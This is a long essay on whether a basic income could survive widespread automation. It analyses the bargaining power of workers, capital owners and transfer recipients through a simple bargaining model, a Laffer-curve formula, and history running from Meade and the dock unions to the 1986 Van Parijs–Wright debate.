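# Automation, Bargaining Power and the Future of Basic Income

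## What the argument says

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no means test and no work requirement. One of the most common arguments for it today is that if machines take over most paid work, a basic income could let people live without wages. Some critics accept that forecast but doubt that the income would last. Most people would then depend on money or services from the state, and they would have little bargaining power over the few whose work or property still produced everything. The critics doubt that those few would keep paying.

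The widely used definition in *About basic income*, from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), has five features: the payment is regular, comes in cash, goes to individuals rather than households, reaches everyone, and carries no means test or work requirement. BIEN doesn't specify an amount, but Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, treats a payment too small to cover basic needs as only a top-up to other income. The difference matters because a government can erode a basic income gradually. If it halved the payment, the scheme would still be a basic income by BIEN's definition, though perhaps not by Nieswandt's. Adding a work test would end the basic income under both definitions, even if most people still received the money.

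### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. Automation shrinks the group of people whose work or property production depends on (the producers).
2. Producers can withhold what they supply, or take it elsewhere.
3. People who live mainly on transfers (the recipients) have nothing comparable to withhold.
4. Policy follows leverage, the ability to get better terms by threatening to withhold something the other side needs.

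The conclusion is that a basic income, once most people depend on it, shrinks, gains conditions or ends.

Nieswandt rejects the first premise. Her example is a shoe factory where 100 workers make 2,000 pairs a day, and a new robot can take over half the work on each shoe. The owner could keep everyone on half shifts at full pay, dismiss 50 people and still make 2,000 pairs, or keep everyone at full hours and make 4,000. Profit per pair is the same in the last two cases, so the owner chooses to make 4,000. This fits the historical record, since American workers produce about five times as much as in 1947 and most employees still report working forty hours a week or more.

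Her example works only if the extra shoes find buyers, as she says, and if the robot cannot finish a shoe without a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects the second condition to fail. He agrees that earlier machines left people doing much more of whatever the machine could not do, but he argues that AI developers look for each remaining gap and train the next model to close it. If he is right, the factory still makes 4,000 pairs but employs nobody.

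The step from leverage to policy is also open to dispute. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human labour in general, gives three reasons why states came to treat people better over the past few centuries. Moral ideas changed, societies grew rich enough to help the poor, and educated and prosperous citizens gave states an edge over their rivals. Only the last involves leverage. According to the essay, automation would remove it, while adding to wealth and changing morals in ways that are hard to predict. So a basic income might survive on goodwill and low cost. Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, describe the same worry about stability in *Controlling the capital after AGI* and point out that developed countries already pay large transfers to people whose labour the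 market values little.

### Scarce workers and owners of machines

The word "producers" covers two groups with different sources of power, and the argument comes in a separate version for each.

In the scarce-worker version, machines do most jobs, but the rest of production depends on a few jobs that only certain people can do. These workers have leverage because they can strike, resign or move abroad. Workers at the top of the labour market already have something like this leverage. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet it fell far behind. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* explains the gap by arguing that money is hard to turn into talent, because outsiders judge talent badly, talent is scarce, and talented people often care more about a mission than about pay.

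In the owner version, the people who own the machines, the data centres and the money to build more have the leverage. Even if they do no work, they can threaten to stop investing or to move their capital to another country. *Is democracy a fad*, an essay on the long-run prospects of democracy, argues that a car manufacturer who fears confiscation can build the next factory elsewhere or not build it, whereas the landed aristocrats of earlier centuries had no equivalent threat. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a basic income that redistributes from capital owners would give them an incentive to move their capital abroad unless countries coordinated. A 1986 dispute over whether a basic income could work under capitalism centred on the same power to withhold investment.

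More automation can push the two versions in opposite directions. While a task still needs a person, automating everything around it makes that person more valuable, because more output depends on the task. Once a machine can do the task, the worker loses that leverage and the machine's owner gains. Copying speeds this up, because firms must compete for one star researcher, while anyone who can pay for the chips can run another copy of an AI that does the same work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on bottlenecks, the steps that hold up everything else, and that if AI removes them, owners of data-centre computing power could capture most of the gains.

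Limiting the power of scarce workers and limiting the power of owners also require different remedies. Training more people for the scarce jobs weakens the workers who hold them and, if anything, helps owners, who can then hire at lower wages. Public ownership of machines weakens private owners but may leave a few indispensable engineers as strong as before. Scarce workers might not oppose the recipients of a basic income. They pay taxes and could strike against its cost, but they could also strike to defend it, and owners could do little about that until they had replaced the strikers.

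Mobile capital helps recipients in one way. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, a review of research on why democracies arise and last, reports the political scientist Carles Boix's argument that owners who can move their wealth fear voters less, because being able to leave limits how much voters can tax them. Owners of oil fields cannot move them, so they have more reason to back authoritarian rule. A finished data centre is also hard to move. If the comparison with oil holds, its owners would be easier to tax than the owner version assumes and more hostile to democracy.

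### What ordinary people have been able to withhold

The third premise is about people losing leverage. That leverage has come from strikes, taxes, military service, spending, votes and revolt, and automation does not affect all of these in the same way.

A strike deprives an employer of the output the strikers would have produced. It loses force as machines produce more of that output, and with complete automation it would cause the employer no loss. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, attributes the strength of modern strikes to industrialisation, which gathered workers into large organisations in cities where they could organise.

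Taxes have also given citizens bargaining power. Governments that needed money for wars raised taxes, and citizens asked for the vote in return. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a state has less reason to look after its people's skills and prosperity once it is funded by AI profits instead of their earnings. They compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Von Knebel is a little more hopeful that the need to pay for wars would keep giving citizens some protection, but that requires citizens with earnings to tax, since a person who refuses to pay tax on a basic income withholds only money the state has just given them.

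Replacing soldiers takes a different kind of automation from replacing office and factory workers. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars, when governments needed large numbers of willing soldiers, and von Knebel, in a review, treats the vote partly as compensation for the risk of fighting. Drones reduce the need for soldiers, though they are unlikely to replace the whole defence workforce soon. Automated surveillance makes unrest easier to detect and stop, and a government that needs fewer soldiers and police has fewer people who might refuse an order. The evidence that the threat of revolt supports democracy is mixed. Von Knebel finds little correlation between heavily armed citizens and democracy, and doubts that fear of overthrow was the main cause of democracy's rise. Cheap autonomous weapons might also reach rebels. A country could therefore automate most of its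 offices and factories while still relying on human soldiers and police, and basic income recipients, or at least those in uniform, could still withhold their service.

Spending gives basic income recipients less bargaining power than it first appears. A common reply to the argument is that owners need customers, and Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP. But when a tax on owners funds the recipients' spending, the owners are in effect buying their own goods and giving them away. They could sell to one another instead. Recipients could still put pressure on one firm by buying from its rivals, but this would not put pressure on owners as a group.

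Automation does not change the legal right to vote, so a recipient's ballot would still count as much as an owner's. Political economists distinguish formal power, which comes from law, from actual power, which comes from wealth, organisation or force. The vote is the main formal power that recipients would keep. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue but decide less. Both claims also need the fourth premise, that policy follows leverage even where the law gives everyone an equal say.

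### Splitting 1,000

A small bargaining model makes the premises easier to compare. In it, recipients and producers can share 1,000 if they agree on how to divide it. Each side has an outside option, which is what it would have without a deal. A side with a better outside option gets better terms because the other side must offer more to keep it from walking away, as the online course Game Theory 101 explains.

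The bargaining rule gives each side its outside option plus half of what is left. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) cites two classic justifications for the even split. John Nash derived it in 1950 from conditions that a reasonable settlement should satisfy, and Ariel Rubinstein derived it in 1982 from a model in which two sides take turns making offers.

In the starting case, recipients could make 200 alone and producers could earn 300 elsewhere. That leaves 500 of the total 1,000, which they split equally, so recipients get 450 and producers get 550. The other cases change one or both of these outside options.

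| Case | Recipients without a deal | Producers without a deal | Left to share | Recipients get | Producers get | What changes in the premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients can still earn something | 200 | 300 | 500 | 450 | 550 | Premise 3 (nothing to withhold) does not yet hold |
| Recipients can make nothing alone | 0 | 300 | 700 | 350 | 650 | Premise 3 now holds |
| Producers cannot leave either | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | Premise 2 (producers can leave) fails |
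| The state can seize the machines and run them at 600 | 600 | 0 | 400 | 800 | 200 | Premises 2 and 3 both fail |

In general, the recipients' share is output plus their own outside option minus the producers' outside option, all divided by two. Losing the ability to earn 200 costs recipients 100, but they gain 150 when producers can no longer leave. In the last row, the threat of seizure is enough, because the state could produce only 600 with the machines and both sides do better with a deal. But the state must act for the recipients, and the owners must be unable to leave first. If the owners could still earn 300 abroad, recipients would get 650 and owners 350.

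In the second row, recipients get 350 despite having nothing to offer because the set-up assumes that producers cannot have the 1,000 unless recipients agree. In a real economy, that consent would have to work through the state, which recipients influence by voting and which can tax, license or shut down a business. If producers could make all 1,000 without anyone's consent, their outside option would be 1,000 and the recipients' share would be zero. The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires that recipients lose their earning power and also become unable to block producers by voting.

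Other bargaining rules give different answers. Someone who already expects 500 has no reason to walk away for 200, so one could treat an outside option as a floor that matters only when it beats an even split. Under that rule, the split is 500 each in the first three rows and 600 to 400 in the last, so recipients lose nothing when their own work becomes worthless. Rasmusen's model is less favorable to recipients, because the side that is more averse to risk gets a smaller share, and people who need the payment for rent probably have more to fear from a breakdown in talks.

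If output also rises tenfold and the producers' outside option rises with it, to 3,000, recipients with no earning power get 3,500. Their share of output falls from 45% to 35%, but they are nearly eight times richer than at the start. A basic income can shrink relative to the economy while buying more every year, so anyone who predicts that it will shrink has to specify which measure they mean.

These figures are invented. To tell which row is closest to a real economy, we need evidence on each separate premise: how many people production still needs, whether workers or owners have won concessions by withholding labor or capital, whether owners leave when taxes rise, and whether people with little to withhold have kept their transfers.

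## 1950s to 1980s: early warnings, and what a few hard-to-replace workers could win

Between 1952 and 1983, a novelist, a committee of American activists and academics, and two economists each warned of an economy with few producers and many dependants. None of them doubted that a rich, automated country could afford to support everyone, but only the economist James Meade argued that people living on transfers would be in a weak position even if the transfers were generous.

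### Vonnegut, the Triple Revolution and Leontief

Kurt Vonnegut did public relations for General Electric for three years, and *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* (Electric Literature, 2019) recounts that he listened to scientists there who wanted to mechanise everything. In his first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), he imagined that they had succeeded. In the town of Ilium, managers and engineers live on one side of a river, almost everyone else lives on the other, and destroying the bridge between them would disrupt few people's daily routines.

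One scene shows how a skilled worker loses his leverage. Years before the story starts, three young engineers recorded the movements of a shop's best machinist, Rudy Hertz, as he turned a shaft on a lathe. Hertz was proud to be picked, and they bought him a beer. The plant's manager can now run as many lathes as he likes from the tape, and nobody in the factory knows whether Hertz is still alive.

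In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, people displaced by machines have enough to eat. According to AEI's *Player Piano Revisited in the Age of AI*, they also get free medical and dental care and a promise of support in old age, while politicians are figureheads. Most of them belong to a make-work corps or to an army that does not trust them with loaded guns, as The Irish Times' *Kurt Vonnegut’s dystopian future has come to pass* notes. When they revolt, the military surrounds them and they surrender. The elite keeps supporting them throughout, but they are miserable because they have lost the dignity of their jobs, and they have no means of changing the arrangement.

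In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the auto worker James Boggs, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on "cybernation", its term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that people gained the right to consume mainly through jobs, so as machines took those jobs, the country could make plenty of goods that the jobless could not buy. It asked for an adequate income for every person and family as a right, replacing unemployment insurance and relief. For the transition it proposed public works, cheap housing, 100,000 extra teachers a year and more use of an excess-profits tax.

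The committee expected elected planning bodies to manage all this, and it said little about why the owners of the machines would go along. It came closest to addressing leverage when it advised trade unions to organise the unemployed and to bargain for people whom machines had put out of work as well as for those still employed.

The forecast in *The Triple Revolution* was wrong, at least for that decade. The committee cited an unemployment rate that had stayed at or above 5.5%, and estimated that 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count. By 1966 unemployment was below 4%. The sociologist Daniel Bell later wrote that the cybernetic revolution "quickly proved to be illusory", as quoted in an encyclopedia article on *The Triple Revolution*.

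Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, made a longer-term version of the forecast by comparing workers with horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph took over some of their work, according to figures from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to 3 million by 1960. Earlier machines had raised the demand for horses, so their owners could not have predicted the tractor's effect from that record.

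Leontief thought that lower wages could only delay replacement, much as smaller rations of oats might have kept some horses on farms a little longer. But in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) pointed out that people, unlike horses, can reason and vote. He wanted voters to demand shorter working hours and transfers to make up the lost income, rather than higher hourly wages, which would only give employers another reason to buy machines. In a 1983 chapter reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget.

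The most direct early answer to the pessimists was that formal power would be enough. Leontief assumed this more than he argued for it, since the voters he knew were also workers whom employers still needed. His forecast has not yet been tested. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) looked back after three decades and found that unemployment had not climbed steadily, but that technology had disrupted workers' lives and contributed to unequal wages.

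### Why Meade wanted to spread ownership

Meade's Stockholm lectures, published as *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), begin with the two functions of a wage, which are to show employers how scarce labour is and to give workers an income. To reflect scarcity, the wage should match the marginal product of labour, the output that one more worker would add. But the income available to share depends on the average product, or output per head. Automation can raise the average product while lowering the marginal product, and an efficient wage then leaves most of the output to the owners of property.

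Meade used a simple formula to show how automation could concentrate income. If *q* is the share of all personal income that people earn by working, a group with a share *p* of property income and a share *l* of earnings receives *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq* of total income. Meade estimated that in Britain in 1959 the richest 5% received 66% of property income and 17% of earnings. With *q* at 85%, that gave them 24% of all income. If automation lowered *q* to 75%, they would get 29%, and at 25% the same formula would give them about 54%. Meade called the extreme case the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", in which a few enormously rich owners would employ a small workforce in the automated industries and everyone else would compete to be their butlers and kitchen maids.

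One of the four responses he considered was to push wages up through unions or a legal minimum, which he called a Trade Union State. If the higher wage applied only in the automated industries, society would split into rich owners, workers lucky enough to hold the protected jobs, and everyone else, whose pay would fall as they competed for the remaining jobs. A minimum that covered every job would leave some people unemployed, and sharing out the work through shorter hours would waste labour.

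Meade thought a Welfare State, which taxes the rich to support the poor, was better than pushing wages up, because wages could stay low enough for employers to keep hiring. But the tax rates would have to be very high, which would discourage work and saving. He also objected that equal incomes would still leave unequal power. People with property can live on their capital for a while, so they can refuse an employer or stand up to a public authority. People without property need an unbroken income, so they have to please an employer or meet an official's conditions. This is much of the modern argument against relying on a basic income.

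That is why Meade wanted a mixture of his other two options, a Property-Owning Democracy and a Socialist State. To spread private property, he suggested taxing gifts and inheritances according to how much each recipient had already received over a lifetime. A rich person could then cut the tax by leaving money to people who had inherited little. To build up public property, he wanted the government to run budget surpluses, pay off its debt and buy income-earning assets. The government could use the profits to pay every citizen an equal "social dividend", a basic income funded by public ownership.

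The British state managed about £21 billion of the country's £50 billion in real property but owed £28 billion, so its net share was minus 14%. Meade did not want that share to reach 100%, because a person with savings is more secure than someone with the same income and no savings.

In the bargaining model with 1,000 to divide, Meade's proposal gives recipients a better outside option. Shares that pay them 200 a year whatever happens would strengthen their bargaining position as much as being able to earn 200 elsewhere. The shares must keep paying during a dispute, though, and a factory's dividends stop when its last few engineers go on strike.

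### The docks

American ports are a good place to test whether workers gain power as their numbers shrink. In 1950 hundreds of men could take weeks to load or unload a ship. By 1975, according to Greenwald's *The Political Economy of Containerization*, dozens of workers did it in hours, because cargo travelled in containers that a crane could lift straight off the ship.

On the West Coast, the longshoremen's union, the ILWU, had won rules that kept the work slow. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes how the men struck repeatedly to stop employers from lifting more than 2,100 pounds in one load. They worked in crews of eight when two to four men would usually have been enough, so four could work while the other four played cards. By the late 1950s the union's leaders had decided that they could not hold out against machines forever and should sell these rules while employers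 would still pay for them.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. In return, employers put $29 million into a fund, with $1.5 million already set aside and the rest paid at $5 million a year for five and a half years. The fund paid for retirement and other benefits, and guaranteed fully registered longshoremen a minimum number of hours' pay each week.

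The guarantee covered hours lost to the new methods but not hours lost to a fall in trade, and all the benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. As part of the deal, the men gave up their freedom to strike over the changes. If a local branch stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of their yearly contribution.

Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million over the contract, so the workers' fund came to roughly a seventh of the savings. The deal also changed what the union wanted. By 1963, Air Freight News reports, the union was complaining that employers were raising output by giving the men extra work, and it was demanding that employers bring in machinery faster.

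Sources disagree about what happened to employment on the West Coast. Carlsson blames the agreement for thousands of lost jobs, while the labour-history site Labor Arts says that the coast's need for labour stayed fairly stable. Both could be largely right, since Pacific trade grew enormously and much of San Francisco's work moved to Oakland, Los Angeles and other ports.

The decline was steeper on the East Coast. In New York, longshoremen's pay rose before containers had much effect on their jobs, because regulation had made workers scarce. A public commission cut the register of waterfront workers from over 51,000 in 1953 to under 25,000 in 1964, mainly by removing casual labourers, and average yearly earnings more than doubled.

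The East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), then refused to accept fewer jobs without a guaranteed annual wage. In the contract that followed, New York employers got smaller gangs and promised eligible longshoremen 1,600 hours' pay a year, whether or not there was work. Later contracts raised this to 2,080 hours, equivalent to a full-time job. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *North Atlantic Longshoremen, 1934-71* (1972), other major ports in the region had generally followed New York's terms since 1934, but some smaller ports farther south could not afford the guarantee and protected gang sizes instead. *Working Class Community of Informal Resistance*, DiFazio's 1981 doctoral thesis, studied the many men in Brooklyn who came to live on the guaranteed pay.

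The Port of New York and New Jersey employed 35,000 longshoremen in the 1950s. When the news site Capital & Main looked into their pay, only 3,500 remained, though they handled far more cargo. Many of them earned more than $100,000 a year. Capital & Main gives four reasons for the high pay: they are few, they are skilled, nobody can move their work elsewhere, and they have had strong unions.

Their small number helped because raising their pay added little to the cost of shipping. According to Greenwald, labour and other dockside costs fell from as much as half of total shipping costs in 1950 to around 1% in 1975. A 10% rise in dockside costs would therefore have added up to 5% to the total in 1950 but only about 0.1% in 1975, a trivial amount compared with the cost of a ship that could not unload.

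In October 2024 about 45,000 ILA members closed ports from Maine to Texas. Before the strike, employers had offered a raise of nearly 50% over six years. After three days they agreed to 62%, which takes the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. The two sides settled automation in January 2025, with a contract that keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets employers add semi-automated cranes if they also add jobs. The East Coast union was strong enough to keep much of the kind of control over machines that the West Coast union had sold in 1960. This fits the scarce-worker version well, but the government was also willing to let the union strike.

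### Governments that were ready for a strike

British miners won one confrontation with a government that resisted their demands and lost another. In late 1973 coal produced most of Britain's electricity, and an Arab oil embargo had made oil, the main substitute, scarce and expensive. The miners banned overtime, and the government put most businesses on a three-day week to save power. When the miners voted for a full strike in February 1974, the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over who governed the country. He lost office, and the new Labour government settled with the miners within days.

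The Conservatives studied this defeat. A party report by Nicholas Ridley, which leaked in 1978, recommended building up coal stocks, arranging imports, fitting power stations to burn oil as well as coal, recruiting non-union lorry drivers, cutting off welfare money to strikers and training mobile police squads. Margaret Thatcher's government still gave way in 1981 when the miners threatened to strike over pit closures, because coal stocks were too low. By March 1984, when the miners did strike over closures, the government had built up stocks and winter was ending.

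The power stations kept running throughout the year-long miners' strike. The union's leaders had not held a national ballot, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. Courts ruled against the union and seized its funds. The government also reduced welfare payments to strikers' families by an assumed amount of strike pay, whether or not the union paid them anything. In December 1984 Gallup found that 51% of the public sympathised mainly with the employers and 26% with the miners. The strike collapsed in March 1985 without an agreement, and most of the pits closed over the next decade.

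The stockpile improved the government's outside option, and the benefit cuts worsened the miners'. The cuts are also a warning for anyone who expects to live on a transfer while bargaining, because the other side may control the transfer.

Air traffic control cannot be stockpiled, so the American government needed another way to withstand a strike. In August 1981 about 13,000 federal controllers struck for higher pay and a shorter week, although federal law forbade them to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then fired more than 11,000. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had stayed at work took over the towers, and the government ordered airlines to cut their schedules. Pilots kept flying, most flights were running again within days, and polls showed that most Americans supported Reagan. The union lost its legal right to represent controllers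 that October.

The fired controllers were hard to replace, and rebuilding the workforce took years. They still lost because the government had enough substitutes to run a reduced service and was willing to accept the disruption. A private port operator would struggle to do either, since it cannot make striking illegal and loses business to rivals during a strike.

Law and politics also affected dockworkers' bargaining power. In 2002 President George W. Bush used the Taft-Hartley Act, which allows courts to suspend some strikes and lockouts for 80 days, to reopen West Coast ports after employers had locked workers out. President Joe Biden refused to use it against the ILA in 2024, a month before an election, and his officials pressed the employers to raise their offer.

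These cases weaken the claim that a few indispensable workers could force everyone else to meet their demands. A government that answers to basic income recipients could stockpile supplies, train substitutes and ban strikes. But it would need time to prepare and people able to do the strikers' work. If only a few hundred people understood a critical system and all of them walked out, the government would have no supervisors to replace them.

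### Who shared in the gains

In the dock agreements, hard-to-replace workers used their bargaining power to win payments for some of the people whom machines displaced. The West Coast fund gave men over 62 a bonus of $7,920 to retire early, and the East Coast guarantee paid men through years when they had little or no work.

But the 1960 guarantee covered only fully registered longshoremen, so casual workers and the union's junior grade got none of the money. The Vietnam War kept the West Coast ports busy, so few men needed the guarantee, and by 1966 the fund held $13 million unclaimed. The union voted to split most of it among 10,000 full-time longshoremen, at $1,200 each. The new contract dropped the weekly guarantee and raised the retirement bonus to $13,000.

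More than a third of the members had voted against the 1960 deal, and younger men were especially critical. Eric Hoffer, a longshoreman and well-known writer, said that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that earlier workers had won. The people who would have become longshoremen later had no vote and got no payment. After a generation or so, most recipients of a basic income would be in the same position, since they would never have held the jobs that the machines replaced.

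The workers who remained did not always stick together either. West Coast employers began hiring "steady men" to run the container cranes, instead of taking whomever the union's hiring hall sent. This tied the most valuable workers to individual companies. The union struck over the practice in 1971 and 1972, in what was then the longest strike in the coast's history, but failed to stop it. The settlement did restore a weekly pay guarantee for registered longshoremen. Much of this matches what Meade expected of a Trade Union State, in which protected workers do well and outsiders do not.

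Unions that represent many occupations have had more reason to bargain for outsiders. In Britain in 1974, the national union federation agreed to restrain wage demands, and the Labour government raised the state pension as part of the bargain. The increase helped millions of pensioners, who had no labor to withhold. In the United States in the early 1950s, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of industrial unions, asked for a say in how employers introduced machines and for protection for workers who lost their jobs.

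*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes rebuilding that link by letting unions run unemployment funds, so that people stay connected to organised workers after losing a job. Union membership in the United States has fallen from about a third of the workforce in the 1950s to about a tenth, so a much smaller share of workers now have a union that could bargain for anyone else.

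## 1977 to 1988: can owners stop a basic income by withholding investment?

Dockers and miners had to organise before they could withhold their labour, and they lost wages while they withheld it. Owners of capital can put pressure on a government without coordinating, if enough of them separately decide not to invest. In 1977 the American sociologist Fred Block and the American political scientist Charles Lindblom each argued that this gives owners power over every elected government. In 1986 the argument became a central objection to a plan for a basic income that would grow until it had largely replaced wages.

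### Business confidence

In the essay that became Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (2020), Block explained pro-business policy by the government's need for economic growth. Many Marxists of the 1970s instead explained it by the influence of business people over officials. Most "state managers", Block's term for the politicians and officials who run a government, do not own factories, and they may dislike the people who do. But they need growth because it fills the treasury and keeps voters content, and growth depends on private firms deciding to invest.

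A firm invests in a new plant if it expects a profit, and that expectation depends partly on politics. When ministers announce a plan that seems likely to hurt profits, some firms postpone projects and some investors move money abroad, even if business leaders neither lobby nor conspire. Unemployment then rises and tax revenue falls, and the ministers either drop the plan or risk losing the next election.

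Lindblom reached a similar conclusion in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. Company managers make decisions, such as how many jobs there are and where, that matter to the public as much as many government decisions do. A government can forbid a company to act, but in a market economy it cannot easily order one to build a factory at a loss, so it has to offer inducements. In a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*, Lindblom stressed that the penalty for displeasing business is automatic. A firm that lays off workers after a costly new rule may only be adjusting its budget, but the layoffs still punish the government.

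Block and Lindblom were describing economies in which most adults worked, so owners' power over government does not depend on automation. In 1977 a government also had reason to fear strikes, as Edward Heath had learned from the miners in 1974, but in a fully automated economy only investors could still threaten it.

Block thought that the power owners get from withholding investment weakens in exceptional circumstances. In a major war, government orders keep factories busy even when investors lack confidence in the future. In a deep depression, firms are investing so little that they have little left to withhold. An AI boom that put many people out of work would be different, because investment would be high and owners would have a great deal to withhold just when the unemployed most needed the government to act.

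### The proposal for a growing grant

The plan came from two political philosophers, Robert van der Veen in Amsterdam and Philippe Van Parijs in Belgium. Van Parijs wrote a first draft in May 1983 and took it to London that September for a meeting of the September Group, a circle of Marxist academics. The final version combined his new case for a basic income with a formal model, from van der Veen's *From contribution to needs*, of how a society might move from paying people for their work to meeting their needs. It was the lead article in a 1986 symposium in the journal *Theory and Society*.

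In *A Capitalist Road to Communism*, Van der Veen and Van Parijs (1986) argued that a society could skip socialism and reach communism with a basic income, which they called a universal grant, while leaving the factories in private hands. Most Marxists thought socialism had to come first. They took the two stages from Marx. Under socialism, workers collectively own the means of production and share out the product according to each person's labour. Under communism, everyone's basic needs are met and a person's share does not depend on how much work they do.

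Their mechanism works through the labour market. Once the grant covers basic needs, nobody has to take an unpleasant job to survive, so employers must pay more for that job, make it less unpleasant or build a machine to do it. Pleasant jobs can pay less, because people will take them anyway. Employers still compete for profit, so they keep finding ways to save labour, which raises output per hour. The government uses this growth to raise the grant until it comes close to average disposable income. By then people work mostly because they want to, and the difference between paid work and free time has nearly disappeared.

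A common criticism of basic income is that people would leave paid work and destroy the tax base that funds it. Frase (2013), in *Curious Utopias*, replies that this is what makes the policy interesting, because once introduced it would keep pushing the economy away from wage labour. He reads the 1986 article as a sketch of where that could lead.

At first, the grant strengthens workers' bargaining power, because employers need them and they can now afford to refuse jobs. Employers respond by automating the jobs that people refuse, which reduces their need for workers. Eventually, the grant supports a population whose refusal to work would cost the owners very little.

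### How high the grant can go

A grant close to average income needs very high taxes, and beyond some point raising the tax rate brings in less money. If people keep too little of what they earn, they work less, invest less, hide income or leave. Economists draw this as the Laffer curve, a graph of revenue against the tax rate that rises and then falls.

A simple formula gives the position of the peak. Suppose an economy would produce 1,000 with no tax, and the government taxes all income at a rate *t*. People keep a share 1 − *t*, and output falls to 1,000 × (1 − *t*)^*e*. The number *e* measures how strongly output responds to the share people keep. With *e* = 0.25, a 10% cut in that share lowers output by about 2.5%. Revenue is

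R = 1,000 × *t* × (1 − *t*)^*e*

A higher *t* raises the share of output collected as revenue but lowers output. Setting the derivative of revenue to zero gives (1 − *t*)^*e* = *e* × *t* × (1 − *t*)^(*e* − 1), which simplifies to 1 − *t* = *e* × *t*. Revenue therefore peaks at *t* = 1/(1 + *e*).

| Response of output (*e*) | Tax rate that raises most | Output at that rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
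| 0.1 | 91% | 787 | 715 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 669 | 535 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 577 | 385 |
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 2 | 33% | 444 | 148 |

In the table, owners who can leave more easily have a larger *e*. If capital becomes easier to move and *e* rises from 0.25 to 1, the most a government can collect falls from 535 to 250, even if no owner makes a threat. Measured responses vary widely with the kind of income and how easily its owners can move it, so no single row describes a whole country.

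Basic income would not get all of this revenue. If schools, courts and defence cost 200, then 335 is left for the grant when *e* is 0.25, but only 50 when *e* is 1. Gough (1996) makes a similar point about disability benefits in *Justifying Basic Income?*, a review of Van Parijs's *Real Freedom for All* (1995). Van Parijs wanted the highest sustainable basic income and would set the tax rate to raise the most revenue, but he accepted that people with severe disadvantages should have first claim on the money. Gough notes that this could reduce the basic income to zero in poorer countries.

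The revenue curve is fairly flat near its peak, so recipients lose little by compromising. With *e* = 0.25, cutting the tax rate from 80% to 60% lowers revenue by 11%, from 535 to 477, but more than doubles what earners and owners keep, from 134 to 318. Recipients might sensibly accept that loss in exchange for political peace.

Van der Veen and Van Parijs wanted the grant to approach average disposable income, a goal that can justify a tax rate above the revenue peak. Suppose basic needs cost 400 and there is no other public spending. With *e* = 0.25, a 97% tax would shrink output to 416 and raise 404. Everyone would be poorer than at 80%, but the grant would be almost all of the average income, and the remaining paid work would hardly affect anyone's standard of living. A richer economy could reach that point at a higher standard of living, which is why the proposal relies on growth.

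Growth can also offset a weaker tax base, as it offset a smaller share in the bargaining model. If automation raised untaxed output to 10,000 and *e* from 0.25 to 1, the maximum revenue would still rise from 535 to 2,500.

Van der Veen himself later challenged the general claim that the least advantaged need the highest sustainable basic income. His *Basic Income versus Wage Subsidies* (2004) compared the two policies in a model of optimal taxation. The comparison also matters for bargaining power, because a wage subsidy reaches people through jobs. Its recipients would still have work to withhold, but the subsidy would not help anyone whom no employer would hire.

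### Capital flight and political disinvestment

Six academics commented on the article in the same issue: Johannes Berger, Joseph Carens, Jon Elster, Alec Nove, Adam Przeworski and Erik Olin Wright. Wright, an American sociologist, argued most directly that owners would not allow the plan to work.

Wright gave two reasons in *Why something like socialism is necessary for the transition*. One was capital flight. Owners would expect the grant to reduce their profits and would move their capital elsewhere, so the economy funding the grant would shrink at once. In terms of the formula above, he predicted that *e* would be very large in any country that introduced the grant alone.

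Wright's other reason would apply even if a government kept capital at home. Owners could still refuse to invest it in order to bring down the government or its policy. He called this the political use of disinvestment. Unlike the owners behind Lindblom's automatic penalty, who are only looking after their profits, these owners would give up some profit for a political result. No value of *e* captures this, because the size of the refusal depends on how much the owners dislike the policy and how well they can act together.

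Wright then considered a "mixed road", in which the state controls much of investment but firms still aim for profit. He thought this could work economically but would be politically precarious, and that only a socialist society could keep the grant growing safely.

He acknowledged that this argument assumed socialism need not produce an authoritarian bureaucracy and that productivity would keep rising under it. He believed both assumptions but did not defend them in the article, and he conceded that if either were false, the mixed road might be the only feasible one. A reader in 2026 who doubts his assumptions about socialism can still accept his objection to the capitalist road, which doesn't depend on them, but would be left with the precarious mixed road.

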